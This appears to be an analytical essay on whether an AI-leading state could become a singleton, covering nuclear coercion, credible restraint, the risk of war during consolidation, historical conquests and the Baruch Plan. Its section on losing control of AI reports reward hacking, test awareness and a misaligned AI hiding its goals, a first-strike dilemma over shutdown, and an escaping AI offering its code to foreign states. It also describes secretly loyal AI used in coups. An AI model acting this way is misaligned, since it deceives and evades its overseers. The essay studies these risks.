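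These findings conflict less than they seem. Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers and counted any success, including successful defence, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied demands for change, many made by or against states without nuclear weapons. They also disagree about which crises to include and what counts as winning. There have been so few nuclear crises that a handful of these decisions can change the result.

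Sechser lists just six successful threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones. The Soviet Union made two, against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States made the rest, against the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq. Only the 1956 threat, in which the Soviet Union demanded that France stop fighting in Egypt, plausibly raised the possibility of a nuclear attack. The Cuban missile crisis is a better example for Kroenig, because the United States had far more warheads and got the Soviet missiles removed. But even in this case, the most famous success of nuclear coercion, Kennedy made a limited demand and promised not to invade Cuba.

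Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the weakness of nuclear threats is less reassuring when applied to AI. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the challenger could seize what it demands, or if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing anything because they destroy it, and using them would provoke horror and isolate the user. A leader that could disable a rival's army without killing anyone, or take over its computers, would meet both conditions. Its threats might succeed where nuclear threats have failed. But the rival would still have to believe the leader's promise of restraint in return for compliance, and a leader that could seize everything with little harm to itself would have no obvious reason to keep that promise.

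### The price of a believable promise

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They define restraint as a policy of not threatening the survival of other countries even after gaining the power to do so easily. They want to avert a preventive war, so they want rivals to believe the promise before the United States gains that power, while an attack could still stop it from doing so.

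They identify two obstacles. The first is the power shift problem described earlier, in which AI makes today's penalties look trivial. The second is the type shift problem, in which intentions change. A government may be sincere about restraint and then lose an election, or the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held such power, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how anyone would use it.

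A common way to make a promise believable is to attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest go through four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leader bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Disgrace after a public pledge |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
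| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds as security |

Sunk and installment costs are almost useless as signals of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leader 20 units worse off, and dominance would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government but nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 units to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it made.

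Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the 100 an aggressive government would gain. Public disgrace is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited, and other governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which would hardly matter to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the penalty would still be above zero, because a country that could outgrow its rivals peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant instead.

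Reducible costs look better to them, because the penalty is material and doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. It still has to be big enough.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

The last part of their formal appendix shows what the type shift problem does to a promise. Let $V_B$ be what the rival loses if the leader subordinates it, and let $c$ be what it loses by starting a preventive war, with $V_B$ greater than $c$. The rival accepts that the present government is restrained, but it thinks there is a probability $p$ that the leader will have turned aggressive by the time it is dominant. Waiting therefore costs the rival $pV_B$ on average. War costs it $c$ for certain, so it holds off only if

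$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If the rival would lose 100 from subordination and 20 from war, it can tolerate a 20% chance of betrayal. If it would lose 90 from war, it can tolerate a 90% chance, so a rival that expects nuclear retaliation needs much less reassurance.

A 20% limit is easy to exceed. If each change of government brings a 10% chance of an aggressive one, the chance that at least one of the next two governments is aggressive is 19%, and for the next three it is 27%. The leader's dominance might last for centuries, and a single aggressive government in that time could be enough to break the promise of restraint, although a rival might care less about the distant future than about next year.

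The result holds only if the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to stop an aggressive government. If the penalty exceeded everything such a government could gain by breaking the promise, it would keep it, and the rival would not need to care who was in power. A large enough penalty is difficult to find, so restraint would probably depend on the government's character, as the formula assumes.

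### Measures available now

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose would need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want an AI system to behave. Its AI systems would then be supposed to refuse to help subordinate another country, even if the president asked. The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, and require a slow, public process for removing the rule from a specification. Regular talks with rivals would take little effort, so nobody would treat what was said there as proof. But the United States could use them to find out whether rivals believed its assurances, and to renew those assurances after a change of government.

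Giving Congress more control over war would make a surprise attack politically harder, but the law would be tricky to draft. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict partly as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week, whereas an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents have also ordered air strikes without asking Congress, in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A rival might reasonably doubt that a new law would hold when the constitution's own rule on declaring war has weakened.

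Trying to reassure rivals can also alarm them. If the United States announces a rule that it will use its secret AI-designed weapons only in self-defence, rivals learn that it expects to have such weapons.

The model specification is the most interesting of these ideas because it could in principle do more than send a signal. If all American AI systems reliably refused to help, the United States could not use them to subordinate anyone. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning an action now that removes the option later. But users can still trick AI systems into doing what their developers forbade, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would have to be sure that nobody had done so, and that no unknown system was running in a secret data centre.

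Even if inspectors could settle all that, two further gaps would remain. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help to build its successor, and every later generation would need the same guarantee. A technology that locked in a rule so firmly could also lock in a bad rule, and it might prevent developers from correcting a system that had gone wrong.

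### Speculative measures

Patell and Guest describe three stronger devices, though they think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of them today. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. Money would be a poor choice because the leader could get it back and then attack. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

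The leader would then have to strike the victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking one of them. But a state able to disarm a nuclear power might well be able to seize a few buildings too. The leader could also build more chips at home, so the deposit would have to grow with its economy.

The second device is the active shield, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. It is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A leader whose whole arsenal worked this way could defend itself but not strike first. The weapons would have to detect attacks correctly, even though the owner would have a motive to fake one and the enemy would have a motive to hide one. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile when it enters certain airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location. Shields would not reassure anyone if the leader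 also kept enough ordinary weapons to strike first.

Under automatic degradation, a system would disable some of the leader's own assets if sensors detected that it had struck first, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty can take effect formally and still fail against anyone powerful enough to ignore it, which is a serious weakness in a device meant to restrain the most powerful state. A false alarm could also cripple a leader that had not attacked.

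Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make believable if rivals are sure that the United States will become dominant and would want to exploit its dominance. Making it believable would then take a great deal of policy effort and probably technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the situation they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure of both. Under the formula, a rival that sees only a 40% chance that the leader will become dominant compares $0.4pV_B$ with $c$. With the earlier values of $V_B = 100$ and $c = 20$, it can tolerate a 50% chance of betrayal instead of 20%. And if the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise needs to hold only until then.

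This makes restraint most useful early, while dominance still looks speculative. It also means that a modest package of laws, talks and specifications could work while nobody is close to starting a war, then fail once visible progress in AI removes the doubts about dominance that it relied on.

### Victors who bound themselves

Powerful states have sometimes chosen to limit themselves. Cebul and his co-authors cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later used treaties to persuade the rest of Europe that Germany wanted nothing more. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for about two decades. Bismarck's successors did not maintain this restraint, which is an example of the type shift problem.

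The political scientist G. John Ikenberry built a general theory from such cases in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or offer them a bargain. If it offers a bargain, it accepts rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states cooperate willingly in return. The victor gains because the rules suit it and may remain in place after its power declines.

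Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945. It had a monopoly on atomic bombs and by far the largest economy, yet it tied itself to its allies through NATO and a set of economic institutions, and Western European governments pressed it to become more involved. He thinks democracies are better at making such commitments, because other countries can watch their debates, lobby their officials and see a change of policy coming. That would give the United States an advantage over China in making promises about AI, at least while outsiders could observe its AI programmes.

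The comparison is encouraging about what institutions can do between friendly states, but its value for a singleton is more doubtful because the Soviet Union, which had the most to fear from American power, stayed outside the bargain and built its own bomb. Western Europe's fear of the Soviet Union also gave it a reason to accept American leadership regardless of American restraint. And the institutions did not always restrain the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany.

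In Ikenberry's theory, the victor accepts limits while it is strong because it expects to weaken and wants the rules in place by then. A leader in AI that expected its dominance to last forever would not have this motive. It might still accept limits to avoid a preventive war, but that reason would disappear once it was safe from attack.

### What a complete guarantee would give up

If a leader overcame all these difficulties and gave a guarantee that its rivals fully believed, they would believe it because the leader really could not subordinate them. This might be because its weapons could not be used for a first strike, its AI systems would refuse to take part, or someone else held assets it needed. But a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a leader that could not act against an independent nuclear power, even one that was rearming, would not be a singleton.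 It might be the richest and safest country in history, but it would have given up the singleton it could have formed alone.

A leader could try to keep its supremacy and promise only that its rivals would survive under it. This aim is coherent because Bostrom's definition allows a singleton that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise leaves people alone. But nobody would be left to enforce the promise, so it would depend on the leader's goodwill, and the rivals would again have to estimate $p$. Some might accept, because a small country that already relies on a stronger one for its defence would lose little, and a rival might prefer a promise it half believed to a nuclear war. But the rivals able to start such a war have the most to lose by accepting.

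The remaining option is to put the power to enforce the promise outside the leader's control, in a joint institution or in machines that follow fixed rules. If that power extended over every state, the result could be a singleton, but the leader would be one of its subjects. Rivals would want a say in writing the rules before they disarmed, and they would have the most bargaining power while they could still fight.

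## The period between gaining a lead and securing control

To control the world, a leader would still have to turn better AI into weapons and factories, disarm everyone who could hurt it, and make sure that nobody could rearm. Until it finished, some of its rivals could fight, and they would know that their chances were getting worse. This consolidation period might last weeks or decades.

### The steps from a lead to control

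Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. Stopping them would take a lot of work, and different people could obstruct each part of it.

When the lead first becomes visible, almost everyone can still resist. Rival states' armed forces are intact, and they can steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or attack it. Foreign suppliers also have power over the leader, because no country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. Forethought notes that if trade stopped, the United States would have to rediscover everything learned by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. A leader could try to hide its lead, but rivals that discovered it late would have more reason to think an attack was coming.

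The leader then has to use its AI to build military forces and industry. In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States even if American AI is far ahead, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. A host government could seize such factories or refuse to export what they made, and a rival could copy the robots or bomb the factories. The leader's own companies might also resist, since they would want to sell their best products abroad.

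Disarming rivals is probably the most dangerous step, because a nuclear-armed state would be about to lose its last means of defence. Its government could refuse and threaten to retaliate. Even if it agreed, its officers could hide some weapons or ignore the order. Disarming rivals one at a time would warn the rest, but trying to disarm them all at once would require much greater capability, and more could go wrong.

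Once the leader began monitoring the whole world, its opponents would be weaker but more numerous. Scientists, companies, dissidents and defeated officers could hide chips, keep copies of AI models or work on biological weapons. They might be unable to win a war, but a singleton has to prevent every serious threat to its supremacy. Even tracking one material in one country can be difficult. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors could no longer establish where its enriched uranium was.

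The leader also has to settle who is in charge of it. Its soldiers, officials, engineers and allies could refuse orders, leak plans or try to take over, and it might lose control of the AI itself. This struggle can begin before the rivals have lost. Whoever controls the leading AI project early may decide how all the other steps go.

### Speed and the chance of war

A fast consolidation gives rivals less time to attack but frightens them more. Suppose war has the same chance $h$ of starting in any month that begins at peace. The chance that it starts at some point during $n$ months is

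$$1-(1-h)^n$$

| Monthly chance of war | Duration | Total chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 27% |
| 1% | 31 months | 27% |
| 1% | 60 months | 45% |
| 0.5% | 60 months | 26% |
| 0.1% | 50 years | 45% |

These rates are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. On these figures, a three-month dash is safer than a five-year consolidation, even though its monthly risk is ten times as high. The consolidation becomes about as safe if the leader finishes in two and a half years or keeps the monthly risk to half a percent.

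The monthly risk of war would rise if rivals came to believe that they could no longer resist after a certain date. A demand to disarm, clear signs that the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself, or a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, would also raise it. Higher nuclear alert levels would add the risk of a false alarm starting a war. The monthly risk would probably fall if rivals were confident that they could still retaliate.

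In a real consolidation, the risk of war would vary from month to month. If it were 1% in 57 of the 60 months and 10% in each of the three months of disarmament, the total risk would be 59%, compared with 45% at a constant 1%. Uncertainty about the monthly rate lowers the total for a given average. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is still 1%, but the total risk over five years is 35%.

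The last row of the table supports haste only if the singleton would end the risk of war, including civil war, and if the war risked now would be no worse than the one prevented. The argument for haste is that a world of independent powers with a 0.1% chance of a great war each month runs the same risk over fifty years as the five-year consolidation. Bertrand Russell reasoned in a similar way when he preferred an early war to a later one in which both sides had the bomb. A rival can make the same calculation and conclude that it should strike before the consolidation gets far.

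### Whether rivals combine in time

Rivals too weak to stop the leader individually might stop it together. Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state threatens to dominate, others will stop it by allying against it, building up their own strength and copying its methods. Scholars drew most of their evidence for this from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues tested the theory on other state systems in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007).

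*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents eight case studies from this research, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers looked at how states behaved as well as how each contest ended, so failed attempts at balancing could still support the theory's account of what states try to do. The usual outcome was hegemony, which they define as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others. Victoria Hui, who wrote the Chinese case, later reported in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* that balancing against hegemony was weak in all eight systems.

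Kaufman and his co-editors offer several reasons why rivals fail to combine against a leader. An alliance protects even those who contribute nothing to it, so each state is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Early on, nobody can be sure which rising state is the main threat, and a smaller enemy next door may seem more urgent than a larger one far away. The leader can also buy off potential members of an alliance. When rivals want to copy the leader's reforms, powerful people at home who would lose from them may resist.

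Eight case studies can't show how often rivals fail. A broader survey in the same book covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press's summary (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) reviews four books and similarly concludes that the strong versions of the theory fail, though a weaker one may survive if it no longer predicts that balancing will produce a balance.

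None of these hegemons was a singleton. Even Rome had the Parthian empire and the German tribes on its borders. Kaufman and colleagues describe how an expanding empire tends to meet new opponents as tribes on its frontier organise into states. They also describe how Russia and the United States entered the European system from its edges and helped to stop would-be conquerors. A leader in AI would already be dealing with every country on Earth, so no new power could arrive from outside to restore the balance.

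### Qin and Napoleon

Qin's unification of China is the case closest to a singleton. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries, alliances and overexpansion defeated would-be Chinese conquerors, much as they later did in Europe. In 356 BC the state of Qin, which had been weaker than the other great powers, began a series of reforms. It gave land to the registered male population, taxed away almost everything above subsistence, conscripted men, and extended its officials' reach to individual households.

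From then until 221 BC, Qin started 51 wars involving great powers and won 47 of them. Other states formed an alliance in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without halting its rise. The six other leading states also attacked each other, in 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars.

Qin made cooperation among its rivals harder through bribery and deceit. In 312 BC it offered the state of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon its ally Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six *li*. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin, which then bribed Wei officials to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective one replaced it. For decades Qi had looked like the main threat, until an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. By the time everyone could see that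 Qin was the danger, most of the other states were too weak to stop it.

For more than a century Qin took territory piece by piece. This limited the strain on its resources, and its neighbours never faced a single moment when they had to unite. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. In 236 BC it switched to rapid conquest, because the strategist Li Si warned that a slow advance would let the other states recover and form another alliance. It conquered the six remaining states between 230 and 221 BC.

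Europe's early conquerors were worse than Qin at turning victories into control. French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, so they struggled to pay for their wars or govern what they won. Revolutionary France replaced much of this with conscription and direct rule, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But allies supplied half of the 600,000 troops he sent into Russia in 1812, and several of those allies later turned on him. Qin raised all 600,000 of the men it sent against Chu from its own people. Hui adds that France's reforms were so sudden that they alarmed the rest of Europe, while Qin's had improved on methods its neighbours already used.

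Two cases can't show which of these differences decided the outcome. If Hui is right, though, a leader in AI would share features with both states. Its sudden leap in technology would cause as much alarm as revolutionary France did, but automated factories and forces might let it do without allies, as Qin did.

Chinese records put the enemy dead in Qin's conquests at about 1.4 million over 130 years, in a region of perhaps 20 million people. *War and Peace* gives a figure of 400,000 for the Zhao soldiers whom Qin massacred after the battle of Changping in 260 BC. Historians suspect that the ancient figures are inflated, but the killing was clearly meant to stop enemy states from rearming, which they could not do after losing their armies and most of their young men. *Coerced Migration and Resettlement in the Qin Imperial Expansion* (Barbieri-Low 2019) cites records of millions of forced relocations,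 including more than a million people in the three years from 213 BC, when the conquest was already complete. Rebellions broke out soon after the first emperor died, and his dynasty fell in 206 BC, although the Han dynasty quickly rebuilt the empire.

Rivals of a leader in AI may do better than Qin's neighbours did. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent can deter conquest on its own, so it doesn't lose its protection if an ally is bribed. There are also few great powers today, which makes it harder for each to leave resistance to the others. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that when there are three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Its examples include the Three Kingdoms of third-century China and the rival dynasties of the sixth century. But both periods ended with one state ruling all of China, so an alliance of the weak may only delay conquest.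 Rivals facing a fast AI takeoff might also have only months to learn to cooperate, whereas Qin's neighbours had more than a century.

### Growing without a war

A leader that relied only on outgrowing everyone else could avoid giving its rivals a reason to unite. The leader, or its trading bloc, would need more than half of world output and would have to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson gives an example where a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level, and the United States still produces more than half of the world's total. He finds a gradual separation more plausible. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon make up even a severe loss.

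Rivals would have several reasons to wait. Their own economies would be growing quickly, they could hope to copy the leader's inventions, and those with nuclear weapons might feel safe. The leader would also do nothing that looked like an attack.

This kind of growth would encourage them to wait too long. Take the two blocs from the earlier example, which start with 60 and 40 units of output, and suppose the larger one's output would become infinite in 20 years under the formula. After 15 years the larger bloc has 75% of the total, only 15 percentage points more than it started with, and the smaller one has doubled its output. The larger bloc then reaches 98% in just under five more years. A rival that waited until its decline was obvious would have little time left to act. If it understood the formula, it would foresee the collapse in its share from the start, and in the bargaining model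 that foresight makes an early attack tempting.

The leader's expansion into space could set a deadline for rivals to act. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources would make its lead permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, and notes that others might try to stop it if they saw what it would mean for them. A rival that had tolerated years of slow relative decline might decide to fight when the leader began a huge launch programme.

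The leader's allies might also hesitate. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first bloc should wonder whether they will be among those 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off. A rival could still use the fear of being excluded later to win over the leader's less trusted partners.

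### Whether the leader would press its advantage

A leader might gain the power to complete a singleton and choose not to use it. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers why human leaders might hold back, using the American nuclear monopoly as his main example, and argues that a machine might be less inclined to hold back.

One reason a leader might not gamble its position on total control is that people usually value extra resources less as they gain more. Suppose a leader controls 60% of the world's resources, and a bid for the rest has a 70% chance of success but leaves it with nothing if it fails. If the leader values resources in proportion to their amount, the gamble is worth 0.7 and holding back is worth 0.6, so it gambles. If it values them in proportion to their square root, the gamble is still worth 0.7 but holding back is worth about 0.77, so it holds back.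 Bostrom thinks an AI could easily value resources in proportion to their amount, for example if its goal were to make as much of something as possible, and would then take risks that most governments would refuse.

Governments also follow rules and habits instead of always seeking the best expected result. Their leaders may misjudge their strength, find conquest morally repugnant, or be unable to coordinate a large organisation in secret. An AI might have a clearer view of its chances, no moral objection, and no subordinates to persuade. A superintelligence might also find a way to take control without much destruction, which would reduce the loss of life and expense that deter human governments.

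Human leaders and AIs differ less sharply than they seem to. Human restraint may fail when the risk falls. In the example, the cautious leader also makes the bid once its chance of success exceeds 77%. Qin's rulers did not hold back either. Not every AI would want unlimited resources. Developers might train one to respect limits or prefer safe bets, and many copies of an AI might have trouble coordinating if their goals differed. Rendall and colleagues report the common argument that power helps with almost any goal, so very different AIs might all seek it, but they also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that nobody can be very confident about how large this danger is.

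Human leaders commanding obedient AI would fall between the two cases Bostrom compares, and this middle case may be the most likely. Such leaders would still have human ambitions but would face fewer obstacles, because they would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate. Rivals would therefore have less reason to be reassured by America's restraint in the 1940s.

### A seizure of power inside the leader

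A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and they can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. AI systems might be openly loyal to one person, such as a head of state who replaces officials with machines that follow only his orders. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that later run the army or the government. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, invent weapons or hack their opponents. The plotters could be politicians, military officers or company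 executives.

A company might also try to outgrow its own government. Davidson calculates that a firm with $1 trillion of factories and equipment would need to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely but not absurd, especially if AI has already gone through a burst of rapid self-improvement. The government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the nine months ended.

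Rivals have less reason to trust an elected government's promise of restraint if a handful of people could overthrow the government before it has to keep the promise. Outsiders could not easily detect whether the government's AI was secretly loyal to someone else. The possibility of a coup therefore raises the probability, in the earlier formula, that a restrained leader turns aggressive. A successful coup would also make peaceful outgrowth easier, because a small group with obedient AI running the economy could forbid companies to sell the leader's technology abroad.

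A failed or prolonged coup could prompt a foreign attack. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that when one of three great powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. Foreign governments might see a power struggle in Washington or Beijing as their last chance to destroy or steal the leading AI. One side in the struggle might even ask them for help.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them to itself. These measures could reassure foreigners a little, because they make a government more likely to survive long enough to keep its promises. They would not stop a legitimate government from lawfully ordering its AI to disarm a rival.

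### Losing control of the AI

The leader might also fail to control its own AI. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for good results, but Rendall and colleagues explain that systems with very different goals can behave the same way in training. They add that some systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Many AI systems can also tell when they are being tested. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by using resources they need, and it would have reason to hide those goals until nobody could stop it.

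The consolidation period could be dangerous in ways the leader did not intend. Rendall and his co-authors describe a possible security dilemma between people and an AI, in which people consider shutting it down before it becomes too powerful and the AI expects them to try. Both might then have a reason to strike first. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A rival might accept such an offer if it expected to lose everything otherwise.

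Loss of control can give a rival a reason to attack even if it largely trusts the leader. Suppose, as before, that subordination would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war 20. If the rival sees a 10% chance that a dominant leader would betray it, the expected harm from waiting is 10, so it holds off. If there is also a 5% chance that the leader loses control of its AI, which would do the rival 300 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting rises to $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 300 = 24.5$. The rival then attacks, provided it thinks an attack would remove both dangers. A promise of restraint could still dissuade it, but only by convincing it that the chance of betrayal is about 5% or less, when it could otherwise tolerate 20%. If it put the chance of losing control above about 7%, it would attack even if it trusted the leader completely.

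A rival that dismisses the danger, or is racing to build the same technology, won't reason this way. Rendall and his co-authors worry that governments will be too complacent about the danger, which would make a preventive war less likely but an accident more likely. This danger differs from the other dangers of consolidation because the leader would be a victim too. A leader that takes it seriously therefore has a selfish reason to slow down and let others inspect its safety measures, and a rival can offer to slow down in return.

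## Whether a singleton could form by consent

In June 1946 the United States offered to get rid of its atomic bombs if the world put all dangerous atomic work under one international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Such an agreement would let a common authority form without conquest or coercion. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

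### The Baruch Plan

The offer began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the raw materials for bombs and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would gain much advantage over the rest.

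Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan tougher. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the punishment could include atomic attack. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

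Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft treaty, as summarised in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) that evening, required the signatories to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted international agreement before any reductions, while the Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb before any meaningful negotiations.

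Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reports that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked his inflexibility, and that at one point only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate showdown. The commission approved his principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. A chronology from the advocacy group ICAAD records that the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948.

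### Who gives up what first

The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States still had the bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets had only "two cards" to bargain with, American ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium. They would have to give up both at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. An inspectors' map of Soviet plants would also have made a good target list for a preventive strike. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first and then had to trust that nobody was building one in secret.

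An example with invented numbers shows why neither order worked. Suppose a completed deal would be worth 60 to each side. The Soviet Union would lose 40 if it revealed everything and the Americans then backed out, so it should go first only if it thinks the Americans are more than 40% likely to finish the deal. The United States would lose 90 if it disarmed and the Soviets cheated, so it should go first only if it thinks the Soviets are more than 60% likely to comply. Both sides can prefer the deal to an arms race and still refuse to go first, which makes this a commitment problem.

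Smaller steps would have reduced what each side could lose at once. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, so it could not disarm in many stages, and a timetable would have revealed how few it had. The last bomb would also have mattered far more than the others.

Inspection raised a similar difficulty. In a 1946 telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador called inspection the basic issue and said Gromyko's proposal was a way of obscuring it. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

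Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, an issue Wallace thought meaningless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond only by threatening war, which they could do whatever the Security Council decided. The Authority would have had no army able to defeat a great power. Baruch himself estimated that a country that seized one of its plants might have a bomb within 12 months. So even if the plan had succeeded, it would not have created a singleton.

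The commitment problem was probably not the only reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Many American officials wanted to keep the monopoly for the bargaining power they thought it gave them. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that agreement would have needed very different conditions, such as equal military power. Still, a government that doubts its rival's promises has good reason to want its own bomb, so mistrust may explain much of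 what looks like a lack of interest in agreement.

### States that have united by choice

States have occasionally given up their independence by agreement. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that two conditions are always present when federations form. The politicians who propose the union want to control more territory but cannot, or would rather not, take it by force. Those who accept want protection from an outside military threat, or a share in what the union might conquer.

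Joseph Parent reaches a similar conclusion in *Uniting States* (2011). He treats union as an extreme form of alliance, which states choose only when ordinary alliances look too weak. They must face a threat that is severe, likely to last, and about equally dangerous to all of them. He compares the United States and Switzerland, which lasted, with the union of Sweden and Norway, which ended in 1905, and Gran Colombia, which broke up around 1830 after the Spanish threat had faded. On his theory, the European Union is unlikely to become a single state unless its members share such a threat.

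The evidence has weaknesses because there are few cases and an outside threat is easy to find in almost any country's history. Anthony Birch, who studied federations in Africa and Asia, argued in 1966 that fear of internal disorder could also drive states to unite. Alfred Stepan later pointed out that some federations, such as India's, came from efforts to hold one country together rather than from bargains between independent states.

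Even so, the pattern is discouraging for a world union, which would have no outside enemy. Nuclear war, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI threaten everyone, but not equally, and each government can hope that others will do the work of preventing them. A leader in AI could itself become the shared threat, and the states it frightened might unite against it, leaving the world with two hostile blocs.

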